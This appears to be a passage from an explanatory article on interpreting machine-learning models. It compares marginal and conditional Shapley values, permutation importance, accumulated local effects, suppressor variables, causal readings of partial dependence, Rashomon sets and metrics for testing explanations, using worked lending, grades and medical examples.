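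Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, proposed that the choice should depend on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let imaginary applicants reset up to ten features to the average, starting with those that the Shapley values ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much further when applicants followed the marginal ranking. This is to be expected, because a feature's marginal share in a model of this kind is the amount that resetting the feature removes. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others.

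Their second, more informative test used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They fitted a kind of linear model that tends to use a few features from each correlated group and leave out the rest. Ranking the genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal values, because conditional averaging also credits genes that the model left out. However, marginal values did about as well with a different linear model, which spreads its weights over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

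Credit for unused features may be welcome to a biologist who wants candidates for further experiments, but it is easy to misread in an audit. Chen and colleagues also predicted deaths within five years from health data on 25,535 people, using a model that left out body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still gave it some credit. Chen and colleagues suggest that auditors could use this to detect a model that relies indirectly on a sensitive feature, though they note that simpler checks for correlation exist. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warn that if a rule forbids a feature and the developers obey it, nonzero credit for that feature could make people think they broke the rule.

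The well-known uniqueness proof shows that only one formula satisfies the axioms once we know what each group of players earns. Sundararajan and Najmi also point out that, for a model, those earnings depend on how we fill in the missing features, so each method of doing so produces its own Shapley values. They favour comparing the case with a single explicit baseline, which ensures that unused features get zero. Someone still has to choose the baseline, and the example with 0 and 1 showed that this choice can matter a great deal.

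### Predictions for people who don't exist

Marginal averaging combines one person's values with another's. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that includes sex and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy to measure its importance requires predictions for pregnant men. The training data contains no pregnant men, so the model's output for them depends on how its algorithm happens to extrapolate. Partial dependence and ICE curves have the same problem.

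Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known formula that added up ten features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Five of the features had equal weights, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance should have ranked all five equally, but for random forests and neural networks it ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. For linear models, the ranking was correct despite the correlation, because these models extrapolate linearly and the true formula was linear. The errors arise when a flexible model is trained on correlated features, which is common in practice.

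Extrapolation can also make the explanation depend on model behaviour that affects nobody. Suppose postcode matched income for every applicant, not just 90% of them. The lender could then replace its model with 50 + 10·x3 + 20·x1·x2, and every real applicant would keep the same score. Yet the partial dependence of postcode, which was flat, would now rise from 40 to 60. Conditional averages would stay the same, because they use only combinations that occur. A developer who controls how a model behaves on unrealistic inputs can manipulate explanations that depend on that behaviour.

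Marginal averaging is still valid for someone who cares about the formula, because the second model does use postcode and would treat people differently if high earners started moving to district −1. But an auditor should know whether an explanation describes how the model treats actual applicants or combinations of feature values that do not yet exist.

### Keeping to realistic cases

One remedy is to redraw a feature from cases that resemble the one at hand, instead of shuffling it freely. Another is to drop the feature and retrain. Hooker and Mentch recommend both. We can compare them on the lending model, with its own scores as the target and squared error as the loss:

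| Increase in error | Income | Contract | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the feature freely | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Redraw it given the other two features | 360 | 800 | 0 |
| Drop it and retrain | 180 | 400 | 0 |

Income ranks first if we shuffle freely and second with either alternative. The lender's model relies on income just as much in all three rows, but in the last two, postcode partly reveals income, so losing income hurts the predictions less. If postcode revealed income exactly, the last two methods would give income a score of zero. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, call this deflation and warn that it can be substantial for correlated features.

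Postcode gets zero in every row, unlike its conditional Shapley value. These methods remove one feature while keeping all the others, so income is always available when they test postcode.

In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important by the usual shuffling measure but quite unimportant when they retrained the model after shuffling. An analyst who used the usual measure to select features might have kept temperature and discarded the year. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues agree that unrestricted shuffling is flawed and propose more restricted designs that reduce or eliminate extrapolation.

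### Estimating conditional averages

In the lending example, we can read conditional averages off a table. With real data, an analyst must estimate from a limited sample how the missing features vary for every possible set of known ones.

The obvious method is to average over people in the data who share the known values, but few people match exactly once several values are known. Sundararajan and Najmi describe the extreme case in which each of a person's values is unique, as exact incomes often are. Whichever feature comes first then identifies the person and gets the whole difference from the average. Averaged over all orders, every feature gets an equal share, whatever the model does. The refused applicant's −10 would be split equally, with −10/3 each for income, contract and postcode. Counting people with similar values as matches avoids this, but the shares then depend on how similar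 the values have to be.

Aas and colleagues, like later researchers, therefore model the relations between features. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) describes two ways to do this. The first is to train a generative model to produce realistic values for the missing features. The second is to train another predictor to reproduce the original model's output when some inputs are hidden at random. Under squared error, the best such predictor returns the original model's average output given the visible inputs. For a temporary worker in district +1 whose income is hidden, it would return 42.

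Researchers are still looking for better estimators. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large networks that were trained on many other tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. *RelShap* (2026) handles the simpler situation in which one feature determines another, as a date of birth determines an age. When the date of birth is known, the age also takes the case's own value. When only the age is known, the method can't recover the date of birth, so it uses marginal averaging. In a linear model with two such features, this moves half of the determined feature's share to the one that determines it.

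These estimates also have errors, so a small share for an unused feature could come from a real correlation or from noise. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) gives confidence intervals for a conditional version of SAGE. Existing software packages for conditional importance lack such intervals. The intervals apply to a feature's importance across a whole population, not to a single applicant's shares.

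*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional version standard, but *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* notes that recent releases of widely used software default to the marginal one. Users who don't check the setting may therefore get marginal values, which answer a different question from the conditional values they read about.

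### Adding up small steps

Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced accumulated local effects (ALE), a replacement for partial dependence curves that stays close to real cases without mixing in the effects of correlated features. Instead of moving everyone to the same value, it moves each case a short distance and adds up the changes. For a numerical feature, the program does the following:

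1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of cases.
2. For each case in an interval, run the model with the feature at the upper end of the interval and again at the lower end, leaving the other features alone.
3. Subtract the second prediction from the first, and average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the value of interest.
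5. Shift the whole curve so that its average over the data is zero.

Before the final shift, the curve at a value v is

ALE(v) = sum, over all intervals k up to the one containing v, of the average of [ f(upper end of k, zᵢ) − f(lower end of k, zᵢ) ]

where the average covers only the cases i that lie in interval k, and zᵢ stands for the other features of case i.

The subtraction removes the effect of correlated features. For example, suppose the model is x1 + x2², x2 is always close to x1, and the interval for x1 runs from 0.3 to 0.4. A case with x2 = 0.36 contributes (0.4 + 0.36²) − (0.3 + 0.36²) = 0.1. The x2 terms cancel, so the curve rises by the correct amount. The average prediction is about 0.39 for cases with x1 near 0.3 and about 0.56 for cases with x1 near 0.4. That rise of 0.17 includes the effect of x2, just as the gap between the two districts includes the effect of income.

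Apley generated 200 cases from this formula and fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The ALE curves were close to the true straight line for x1 and the true parabola for x2. Partial dependence was far too high for small values of x1, because it averaged the tree's predictions for cases with a small x1 and a large x2. The curve matched the tree's output, but those predictions were unreliable because the data contained no such cases. In 50 repetitions with neural networks, partial dependence was badly wrong in many, while ALE was close to the truth in all of them.

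ALE is also faster because it needs only two predictions per case, however many intervals there are. Partial dependence needs one prediction per case for every point on the curve, so a curve with 50 points takes 25 times as many predictions as ALE.

ALE is harder to interpret when correlated features interact. Suppose the model is x1·x2, and both features have bell-shaped distributions with an average of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. Partial dependence for x1 is flat at zero, while the ALE curve is ρ(x1² − 1), which is U-shaped if ρ is positive. For any one case, though, the prediction follows a straight line as x1 changes, so no case follows the whole curve. The U appears because cases with a low x1 mostly have a negative x2, so their lines slope downwards, while the lines for cases with a high x1 mostly slope upwards. Apley calls the debate over which curve is better "largely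 academic", because a reader has to look at the interaction in either case.

Choosing the interval width also requires a compromise, because wide intervals move cases far enough to create unrealistic combinations, and narrow ones contain few cases, which makes the averages noisy. A feature such as occupation or postcode has no natural order, so there is no obvious next value to move to, a limit that *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) also notes. If a feature has only two values, as in the lending model, the only possible step crosses its entire range.

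An ALE curve shows how predictions respond to a feature, but it does not rank features by importance. Zhu and Apley built an importance measure on the same small steps. They say it avoids extrapolation and doesn't understate the importance of correlated features.

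## When does an explanation of the model say something about the world?

Lenders explain a model because they make decisions with it, but scientists often have little interest in the model itself. They fit one to data about crops, patients or schoolchildren and hope that explaining it will teach them about the subject. But an explanation that describes the model with complete accuracy can still be wrong about the subject.

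The best-known defence of this hope is Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling* (2001), which describes two cultures of data analysis. People in the first assume a formula for how nature produced the data, such as a straight line plus random error, and draw conclusions from the fitted numbers. People in the second treat nature's mechanism as unknown and look for any algorithm that predicts well. Breiman thought statisticians' almost exclusive commitment to the first had led to questionable conclusions. He argued that the second could be more informative as well as more accurate, even on small datasets.

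Many scientists now work in the second culture, with some unease. Freiesleben and colleagues cite a survey of more than 1,600 scientists in which almost 70% feared that machine learning could lead to reliance on pattern recognition without understanding.

### Auditing a model and learning from it

Freiesleben and colleagues separate two reasons for interpreting a model. An auditor wants to know about the model itself, for example to find faults or check that it obeys the law, so even its behaviour on impossible inputs may interest her. A scientist cares about a property of the model only if it corresponds to a property of the phenomenon being studied. The researchers think that many disputes about explanation methods, such as the one over marginal and conditional averaging, come from confusing these goals.

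In the lending example, changing the contract moves every applicant's score by 40 points, and an auditor should report that. But if people's ability to repay depended only on income, as in an earlier example, the same finding would be false as a statement about repayment. The model would then predict repayment worse than a rule that gives everyone a score of 50, so an economist should not use it to study repayment.

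### From a question about grades to an answer

For models that do predict well, Freiesleben and colleagues propose four steps:

1. State the scientific question as an estimand, an exactly defined quantity.
2. Find a calculation that would give this quantity if the model were the best possible predictor. They call such a calculation a property descriptor.
3. Apply it to the real model, using the available data.
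4. Work out how uncertain the result is.

They illustrate the steps with the school grades from the first section. The straight line has a slope of 0.77, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.91. The interval allows for chance in the choice of students, but it is calculated on the assumption that the relation is a straight line. On students whose data was set aside for testing, the line's average squared error was 16.0, or a typical error of 4 points on the 20-point scale. A neural network that used all the available features, such as age and parents' education, reduced this to 8.9, or about 3 points. A linear model with all the features had an error of 12.4, so roughly half of the improvement came from the extra information and half from the network's flexibility.

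The network predicts better, but none of its weights corresponds to the 0.77. To recover something like it, the researchers start by asking what maths grade we should expect from a student with a given Portuguese grade. The estimand is the average maths grade among students with that Portuguese grade.

The network's predictions also depend on many other features, so the second step is to average over them. Suppose two-thirds of the students with 10 in Portuguese study little and average 8 in maths, while the other third study a lot and average 11. The whole group then averages 2/3 × 8 + 1/3 × 11 = 9. In the same way, averaging an ideal model's predictions over the real students with a given Portuguese grade gives exactly the estimand. This average is the conditional version of partial dependence.

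The researchers had too few students with some grades for the third step, so they made six extra copies of the data and shifted the Portuguese grade by 1, 2 or 3 points up or down. They reasoned that a student's performance and a teacher's marking vary by about that much. The resulting curve rose only between Portuguese grades of 8 and 17 and was roughly flat elsewhere, which a single slope of 0.77 would not have shown.

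The fourth step casts doubt on the flat parts. The confidence bands were narrow between 8 and 17 and wide outside that range, where the data contained few students. Most of the uncertainty came from the model, which would have been different with other training data. The study therefore supports a relation in the middle of the scale but does not settle whether one exists at the ends.

Other questions call for other methods. These are some of the pairs that Freiesleben and colleagues list, applied to the grades:

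| Question | Method |
|---|---|
| What maths grade should we expect if we know only the Portuguese grade? | Conditional partial dependence |
| How does one student's expected grade vary with study time, if her other features stay the same? | ICE curve |
| How much worse can we predict maths if we know everything except the Portuguese grade? | Conditional permutation importance |
| How much does a feature improve predictions on average, over all sets of features we might already know? | SAGE |
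| How does learning a feature change the expected grade of one student, on average over those sets? | Conditional Shapley value |
| Which realistic students resemble this one but have a higher expected grade? | Plausible counterfactuals |

Given enough data, two methods for the same estimand must agree. Methods for single students give less certain results, because few people in the data closely resemble any one student. These methods are better for suggesting hypotheses than for testing them.

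Freiesleben and colleagues concede that the network can be skipped here, since the average maths grade for each Portuguese grade can be computed straight from the data, and that early comparisons favour direct statistical methods for standard tasks such as estimating importance. Their reasons for using a model anyway are mainly practical. Scientists may have access to a powerful model but not to its data, or may have built one for prediction and want further insight with little extra work. They also agree with Rudin that scientists should prefer a readable model if it predicts equally well, but say that such models can be hard to find.

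### A feature that helps without being informative

Even a perfect model can mislead someone who looks for the features that matter. Suppose the outcome z is +1 or −1, and an instrument measures it with interference, so that x1 = z + noise. A second instrument records only the interference, so that x2 = noise. Subtracting one reading from the other removes it:

x1 − x2 = z + noise − noise = z

The model f = x1 − x2 is therefore always right. If the noise is also +1 or −1, independently of z, there are four equally common cases:

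| Outcome z | Noise | x1 | x2 | x1 − x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 2 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

Knowing only x2 doesn't help you guess z, because each value of x2 occurs equally often with both outcomes. But when x1 is 0, you need x2 to determine z. Statisticians call a feature like x2 a suppressor variable. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a good model needs a person's age to identify an unusual reading.

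Wilming and colleagues worked out what popular methods return for a more general version of this problem, in which the noise is Gaussian and the two features share only part of it. The table shows what the methods return for x2 when applied to the four cases above. For methods that explain a single prediction, it uses the second case.

| Method | Result for x2 |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −1 |
| Partial dependence | Falls by 1 for each unit of x2 |
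| Permutation importance | Shuffling raises the squared error by 2 |
| Marginal Shapley value | 1, while x1 gets 0 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 1/2, the same as x1 |
| Nearest counterfactual | Raises x2 by 0.5 and lowers x1 by 0.5 |
| Average prediction given x2 | Always 0 |
| Covariance with the prediction | 0 |

With marginal averaging, the suppressor x2 gets all the credit for a correct prediction, even though it is unrelated to the target. Conditional averaging still gives it half, and LIME also gives it weight. Looking only at the highest-ranked features does not fix this, because x2's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature.

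The last two rows belong to methods that depend on how the features vary together in the data. Haufe and others based Pattern, their method for linear models, on the covariance. Wilming and colleagues found two more measures that gave x2 a value of zero. One uses the spread of the average predictions in the second-to-last row, and the other is a version of Shapley values based on R².

### What the suppressor does and doesn't refute

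Haufe and colleagues think these results show that feature scores can't serve most of the purposes people use them for. They argue that those purposes all require a feature with a clearly nonzero score to be statistically related to the outcome.

A radiologist who checks whether a model used the right part of an image may reject a correct model because it also used a disease-free area to correct for lighting. A biologist may spend years studying a gene that the model uses but that has nothing to do with the illness. A doctor who changes a suppressor may improve the predicted outcome without making the patient any less ill. Choosing a simple model doesn't prevent these mistakes, since they can happen even with x1 − x2.

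The argument also applies to audits for discrimination. If a hiring model gives weight to a protected characteristic, the weight may exploit a link between that characteristic and job performance, or it may remove the characteristic's influence from another feature, such as a biased test score. The weight alone doesn't show which. In the table of four cases, f contains x2, yet its average output is the same for both values of x2. The lending model's formula doesn't contain postcode, but its average scores differ between districts by 16 points. Someone who asks whether a model "uses" a feature could mean that its formula contains the feature or that its average output varies with it.

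Defenders of these methods can reply that the scores are correct about the model. The output of x1 − x2 does depend on x2. If a developer trusted a score of zero and removed the second instrument, the model would be right only 75% of the time, because it would have to guess whenever x1 was 0. Haufe and colleagues accept that developers may want to know which features a model uses so that they can remove the rest. They object to treating a list of those features as an answer to the other questions.

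The importance of x2 is also a fact about the data. If we redraw x2 from cases with the same x1, as conditional permutation importance does, the squared error rises by 1. This shows that x2 adds information about the outcome once we know x1. In the grades study, the same kind of test showed that the Portuguese grade adds information about the maths grade beyond the other features, with a 90% confidence interval that excluded zero. That is a finding about students, but it doesn't establish that the two grades are related when we ignore the other features. The curve of average maths grades supports that claim.

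People very often infer that a feature is related to the outcome because it scores as important. The suppressor is a counterexample, but it does not show that the scores are meaningless. Requiring every score to track a direct relation with the outcome would mislead the developer, even though it would suit the biologist.

### When partial dependence shows an effect

Scientists and doctors usually want to know what would happen if they changed something. They can't learn that from a relation in the data alone, however accurately a model captures it. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, point out one way to draw a causal conclusion from a model. Friedman's formula for partial dependence is the same as a formula Judea Pearl published in 1993 for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data.

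For the curve to show a causal effect on the real outcome, three conditions have to hold:

- The model's predictions are close to the true average outcomes.
- None of the other features is an effect of the feature that we vary.
- The other features account for everything that influences both this feature and the outcome.

The full version of the last condition is stricter, because adjusting for the wrong feature can create a misleading relation instead of removing one. No amount of data on the features alone can confirm the last two conditions, which depend on knowledge of how the world works.

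Zhao and Hastie tried this on house prices in 506 areas around Boston. They assumed that air pollution affects none of the other recorded features, such as crime or the number of rooms, and that these features include every common cause of pollution and prices. Under those assumptions, pollution hardly affected prices until nitrogen oxides reached about 0.67 on the dataset's scale, and then prices dropped. They say the assumptions are their subjective judgement, and that the drop could still come from something nobody measured.

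Distance from the city's employment centres breaks the second condition. In the raw data, houses further out cost more, but in the individual curves from a random forest, prices fall as distance increases, mostly very close to the centre. A likely reason is that central areas have more crime, which lowers prices there. The curves hold crime fixed, so they leave out this part of the effect.

A made-up formula shows how the sign can change. Suppose that

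price = 100 − 2 × distance − 3 × crime

and that crime = 10 − distance. Partial dependence falls by 2 for every kilometre. But moving a house one kilometre further out would also lower crime by 1, which adds 3 to the price, so the price would rise by 1. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) proves that partial dependence shows what it calls the natural direct effect, in which all other features keep the values they had before the change. It proposes a separate plot for the total effect, which lets the other features respond. Drawing that plot requires a causal model of the features.

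The suppressor example fails for the same reason. Partial dependence falls by 1 for each unit increase in x2, although the noise has no effect on the outcome. The noise does affect x1, but the curve does not include that effect.

Sometimes the relation is real but still dangerous to use for decisions. Zhao and Hastie recount a project in which an algorithm learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. Hospitals had been sending these patients directly to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that treated them as low-risk and sent them home would have removed the care that kept their risk low.

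### Equally good models, different explanations

Zhao and Hastie also fitted three algorithms to data on 398 cars. In all three models, acceleration had only a small effect on fuel economy after accounting for weight, engine size and other features, but the curve rose in some models and fell in others. A scientist who had fitted only one would not have known that the direction depended on the algorithm.

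In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici therefore study a whole set of models together. They choose a reference model and a tolerance ε, and include every model of a given type whose expected loss is at most ε above the reference:

expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference + ε

Researchers call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

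The lending example shows how wide the range of explanations can be. Suppose a developer wants to predict a real outcome that happens to equal 50 + 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2. Postcode x3 matches income x1 for 90% of people, so a model can shift some of its weight from one to the other:

50 + (10 − b)·x1 + b·x3 + 20·x1·x2

A model of this form is wrong only for the 10% whose postcode and income differ. It misses their outcome by 2b, so its average squared error is 0.1 × (2b)² = 0.4b². With a tolerance of 10, b can be anything from −5 to 5, and every such model has an R² of at least 0.98. Yet living in district +1 adds 10 points in one of these models, subtracts 10 in another and makes no difference in a third. The permutation importance of postcode ranges from 0 to 40.

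Fisher, Rudin and Dominici report this kind of range instead of a single score. If the lowest importance in the range is well above zero, every good model of that type relies on the feature. This is much better evidence about the data than one model's reliance on the feature. If the range includes zero, the data do not show that a good model needs the feature. The range depends on the chosen model type and tolerance. It also does not rule out suppressors, since every good model may need one.

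A range for each feature also hides the trade-offs between features. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all features together. A plot of these records would show that, among the models above, those with more weight on postcode in favour of district +1 have less weight on income. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that the set of good models can change with the data, which makes importance scores computed from it unstable. It therefore measures importance across good models on many resampled datasets. For complicated types of model, however, finding all the good models is computationally hard.

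### Confidence bands from refitting

An easier check is to train the same type of model several times. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, distinguish three reasons why a model's curve may differ from the true one. The learning algorithm may be systematically wrong, the particular training data may have shaped the model, or the curve may average over too few cases. Retraining measures the errors that come from the last two.

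Their procedure draws about 15 samples from the data, trains a model on each, and calculates a curve from the cases left out of that sample. The average of the 15 curves is the estimate, and their spread determines the width of the band. But the samples overlap, so the models resemble each other more than models from fresh data would. To allow for this, the researchers estimate the variance of the average curve at each point as

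(1/m + n2/n1) × variance between the curves

where m is the number of models, n1 the number of training cases and n2 the number left out. With 15 models and 63.2% of the data in each training set, the correction makes the band about three times as wide.

In simulations, uncorrected 95% bands for partial dependence contained the target in only 33% to 59% of cases, depending on the model and the data, while corrected bands contained it in 80% to 98%. Results for permutation importance were less consistent, with corrected bands containing the target in 59% to 99% of cases. Training many more models did not help, because it narrowed the bands without adding any information to the data.

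Molnar and colleagues applied this to heart disease in 918 people. A single random forest ranked cholesterol among the most important features, but the average over 15 forests ranked sex above it. Only two features had confidence intervals that excluded zero: the type of chest pain and a measurement from the heart's electrical trace. One forest's curve had a bump around age 50 that was smoother in the average, so part of the bump was probably an accident of that forest. A researcher who published the single forest's ranking would have claimed far more than the data supported.

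The target in those simulations was the average curve the algorithm would produce over many datasets, which can differ from the truth. If someone fits straight lines to a curved relation, all 15 lines may agree closely and be wrong in the same way. Filling in missing data with estimates adds further uncertainty, which *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) examines.

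### A pattern in fragments of DNA

Data from new people can catch errors that refitting on the old data would repeat. For example, in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente examined a neural network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood, and found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. They then built a much simpler classifier based on fragment length, and it still worked on a separate group of patients.

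The simple classifier answers the objection about suppressors, because fragment length would have predicted little by itself if it had only helped the network correct for something else. Both companies have an interest in the result, and other laboratories would need to repeat it. A successful prediction also doesn't show whether the disease changes how DNA breaks up or whether some other condition affects both.

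## How can an explanation be tested?

The Alzheimer's researchers could test their finding about DNA fragments on new patients. An explanation of a model is harder to test because there is usually no record of the right explanation to compare it with. Even without such a record, running the model once is enough to confirm a counterfactual, but not a list of feature scores. Data scientists therefore often apply several methods and check whether the scores agree.

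### How often methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results conflicted. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and instead looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

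The researchers turned these habits into six measures. Feature agreement is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared features in the same position, sign agreement counts only those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement requires both. Rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement compare the order of any set of features the user cares about.

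They then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on models of re-arrest risk, credit risk, news topics and photographs. For the news model, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. For photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. But for individual pixels, SmoothGrad had a correlation of only 0.001 with integrated gradients, which adds up slopes on the way from a baseline to the case.

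In a second study, 25 researchers and data scientists saw pairs of explanations that conflicted strongly. When they noticed a disagreement, they chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, and the gradient multiplied by the input in only 7%. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date, a match with their own intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Intuition is a poor guide for a developer looking for faults, because an explanation that reveals a fault will often be surprising.

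### Different questions or errors?

Two explanations can conflict on these measures without either being wrong. The gradient for the refused applicant's contract is +20, because a permanent contract would raise her score. Her Shapley value for contract is −10, because her temporary contract lowered it. Sign agreement counts this as a conflict, although both numbers are consistent with the temporary contract hurting her score. Multiplying the gradient by her contract's value of −1 gives −20, which has the same sign as the Shapley value. Plain gradients and gradients multiplied by the input consistently disagreed in the same way on the re-arrest data.

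Krishna and colleagues used enough samples that sampling noise is unlikely to have caused most of the disagreement they found between explanation methods. They suggest that disagreement may grow with a model's complexity because each method misses the true explanation in a different way. This assumes that there is one true explanation, but exact calculations give several answers even for the very simple lending model.

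Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, propose checking for other causes before reporting that two methods disagree:

1. Check that both methods explain the same output and use the same features. Income's Shapley value was 0 when we divided the applicant's score and −0.25 when we divided the decision.
2. Compare their baselines and how they fill in missing features. Postcode's share was 0 with marginal averaging and 4/3 with conditional averaging.
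3. Compare each result with one from many more samples, since two short runs of LIME can differ by chance.
4. Report a real disagreement only if none of these accounts for the difference.

The applicant's gradient and Shapley values could pass all of these checks and still differ, because the two methods handle the interaction between income and contract in different ways. Herbinger and colleagues therefore include how methods handle interactions in their definition of disagreement.

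The same method can give different explanations for models that make the same prediction. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined pairs of such models across 20 datasets. In 76.8% of pairs, the models differed in at least one of their top three features, and in 8.0% they shared none. These differences aren't necessarily errors, since models can reach the same prediction in different ways.

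Bordt and colleagues think it is absurd to expect a benchmark to decide whether the mean or the median is better for interpreting data, or to expect benchmarks to give explanations their meaning. A test can still measure how well an explanation serves one stated purpose.

### Rebuilding the predictions

One such job is to describe how predictions vary with each feature. Selbæk and Hammer test this by trying to rebuild a model's predictions from the explanation alone:

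1. They compute the explanation on the training data.
2. They turn it into one curve per feature. Partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) already provide curves. For SHAP and LIME, they sort the cases into about 20 groups by the feature's value and average its contributions within each group.
3. For a new case, they read one number off each curve, add up the numbers and shift the total to the right average level.
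4. They measure how closely these totals match the model's predictions on held-out cases, using R².

They fit nothing except that average level, so a good result can't come from a flexible learner that fills gaps in the explanation.

The lending model's partial dependence curves add up to its best additive copy, 50 + 10·x1, which has an R² of 0.20. Swapping the two ends of the income curve would change the total to 50 − 10·x1, which is off by 40 points for half of the applicants and exact for the rest. R² would fall to 1 − 800/500 = −0.60, which is worse than predicting 50 for everyone.

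Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets and 9 simulated ones, with four types of model: random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They also damaged the explanations by shuffling the values along each curve. This keeps the sizes of the effects but attaches them to the wrong feature values. The table shows the average R² on the real datasets:

| Method | Intact | Shuffled |
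|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.80 | −0.42 |
| ALE | 0.71 | −0.74 |
| Partial dependence | 0.70 | −0.65 |
| LIME | 0.54 | −0.22 |

The test score depends on the content of the explanation. LIME scores low partly because its software shrinks the coefficients. When a regression was allowed to rescale each curve, SHAP's lead over LIME fell from 0.26 to 0.06.

As a control, the researchers plotted the model's average prediction for each value of a feature, without using any explanation method. After rescaling, these plots reached 0.78, compared with 0.82 for SHAP and just over 0.80 for partial dependence and ALE. These three methods improved on the control only slightly, and ALE's lead could be due to chance. LIME's rescaled curves reached 0.76, which is below the control.

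SHAP's lead over partial dependence also depends on the data. The lead averaged 0.096 across the 13 real datasets, and SHAP was ahead on 12 of them. In five simulated designs with independent features, SHAP was behind every time, by 0.005 on average. Theory predicts this, because with independent features the sum of partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary. Selbæk and Hammer left out one real dataset because partial dependence failed so badly on it for one model that the result dominated the averages. They acknowledge that this removed a clear example of the failure they warn about.

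A low score on this test can mean that the explanation is poor or that the model relies on interactions, as the 0.20 for the lending model shows. An explanation can also score above zero by citing a feature the model doesn't use. One that added 8 points for district +1 and subtracted 8 for district −1 would get an R² of 0.13, although the model doesn't use postcode. The test therefore suits a developer who wants a summary of typical predictions better than an auditor who asks what the model uses. It also doesn't measure whether people can understand the explanation. Selbæk and Hammer note that an explanation with its information scattered over forty features would score well but be useless in practice.

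Selbæk and Hammer also compared the rebuilt predictions with real outcomes, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original models averaged 0.917, the SHAP curves 0.895, and an additive model trained directly on the outcomes 0.900. They think this weighs somewhat against Rudin's advice to use readable models, since a user can keep the black box's accuracy and still get nearly as much information as the readable model offers. But they attribute the black box's remaining advantage to interactions, which the curves leave out, so readers of the curves would not see the part of the model that justified using it.

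### Which quality metrics notice damage?

Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics for explanation quality. Selbæk and Hammer checked five of them, along with their own test, by measuring how often each gave an intact explanation a better score than a damaged one, which random guessing would do half the time.

| Metric | What it measures | Right when noise was as large as the effects | Right when values were shuffled |
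|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | Whether replacing features with averages changes the prediction as their scores imply | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Rebuilding test | R² of the rebuilt predictions | 96.2% | 99.5% |
| Max-sensitivity | How much the explanation changes when the case changes slightly | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| Infidelity | Error in predicting the effect of small random changes | 88.7% | 34.7% |
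| Sparseness | How unevenly the scores are spread | 36.1% | 29.1% |
| Complexity | How many features share the credit | 33.3% | 28.3% |

Infidelity usually gave shuffled explanations the better score. The researchers think this is because the measure depends mostly on the size of the effects, which shuffling preserves. Sparseness and complexity gave damaged explanations better scores at every level of damage. Both give better scores to explanations that concentrate the credit on a few features, and random noise tends to inflate the credit of a few features. A better score on these two measures therefore doesn't mean an explanation is more accurate, though they can still be useful to someone who wants a short explanation.

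Max-sensitivity did well here, but it measures stability, not accuracy. An explanation that gave every applicant the same numbers would get a perfect score. The experiment may also favour the rebuilding test, because the researchers damaged curves and that test uses curves. Even so, the rebuilding test did no better than faithfulness correlation.

Another common test is to delete the features with the highest scores and see how far the prediction falls. As with permutation importance, the prediction may fall only because the altered case is unrealistic. Sarpong and Commey describe retraining the model without those features as a remedy. But a retrained model can use a correlated feature in place of a deleted one, as with income and postcode, so a correct explanation of the original model could fail this test.

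### Planting the answer

Researchers can also build a model whose correct explanation they know. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers by Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues. The team adds a word that signals the correct label to the training data, confirms that the trained model relies on it, and checks whether an explanation method ranks it among the most important words.

The confirmation matters because a model can predict well without using the planted feature. It can also rely on a suppressor variable, so a list of features related to the outcome is not a safe answer key. A list of words that people consider relevant is not safe either, because a method could match it perfectly while the model relied on something else.

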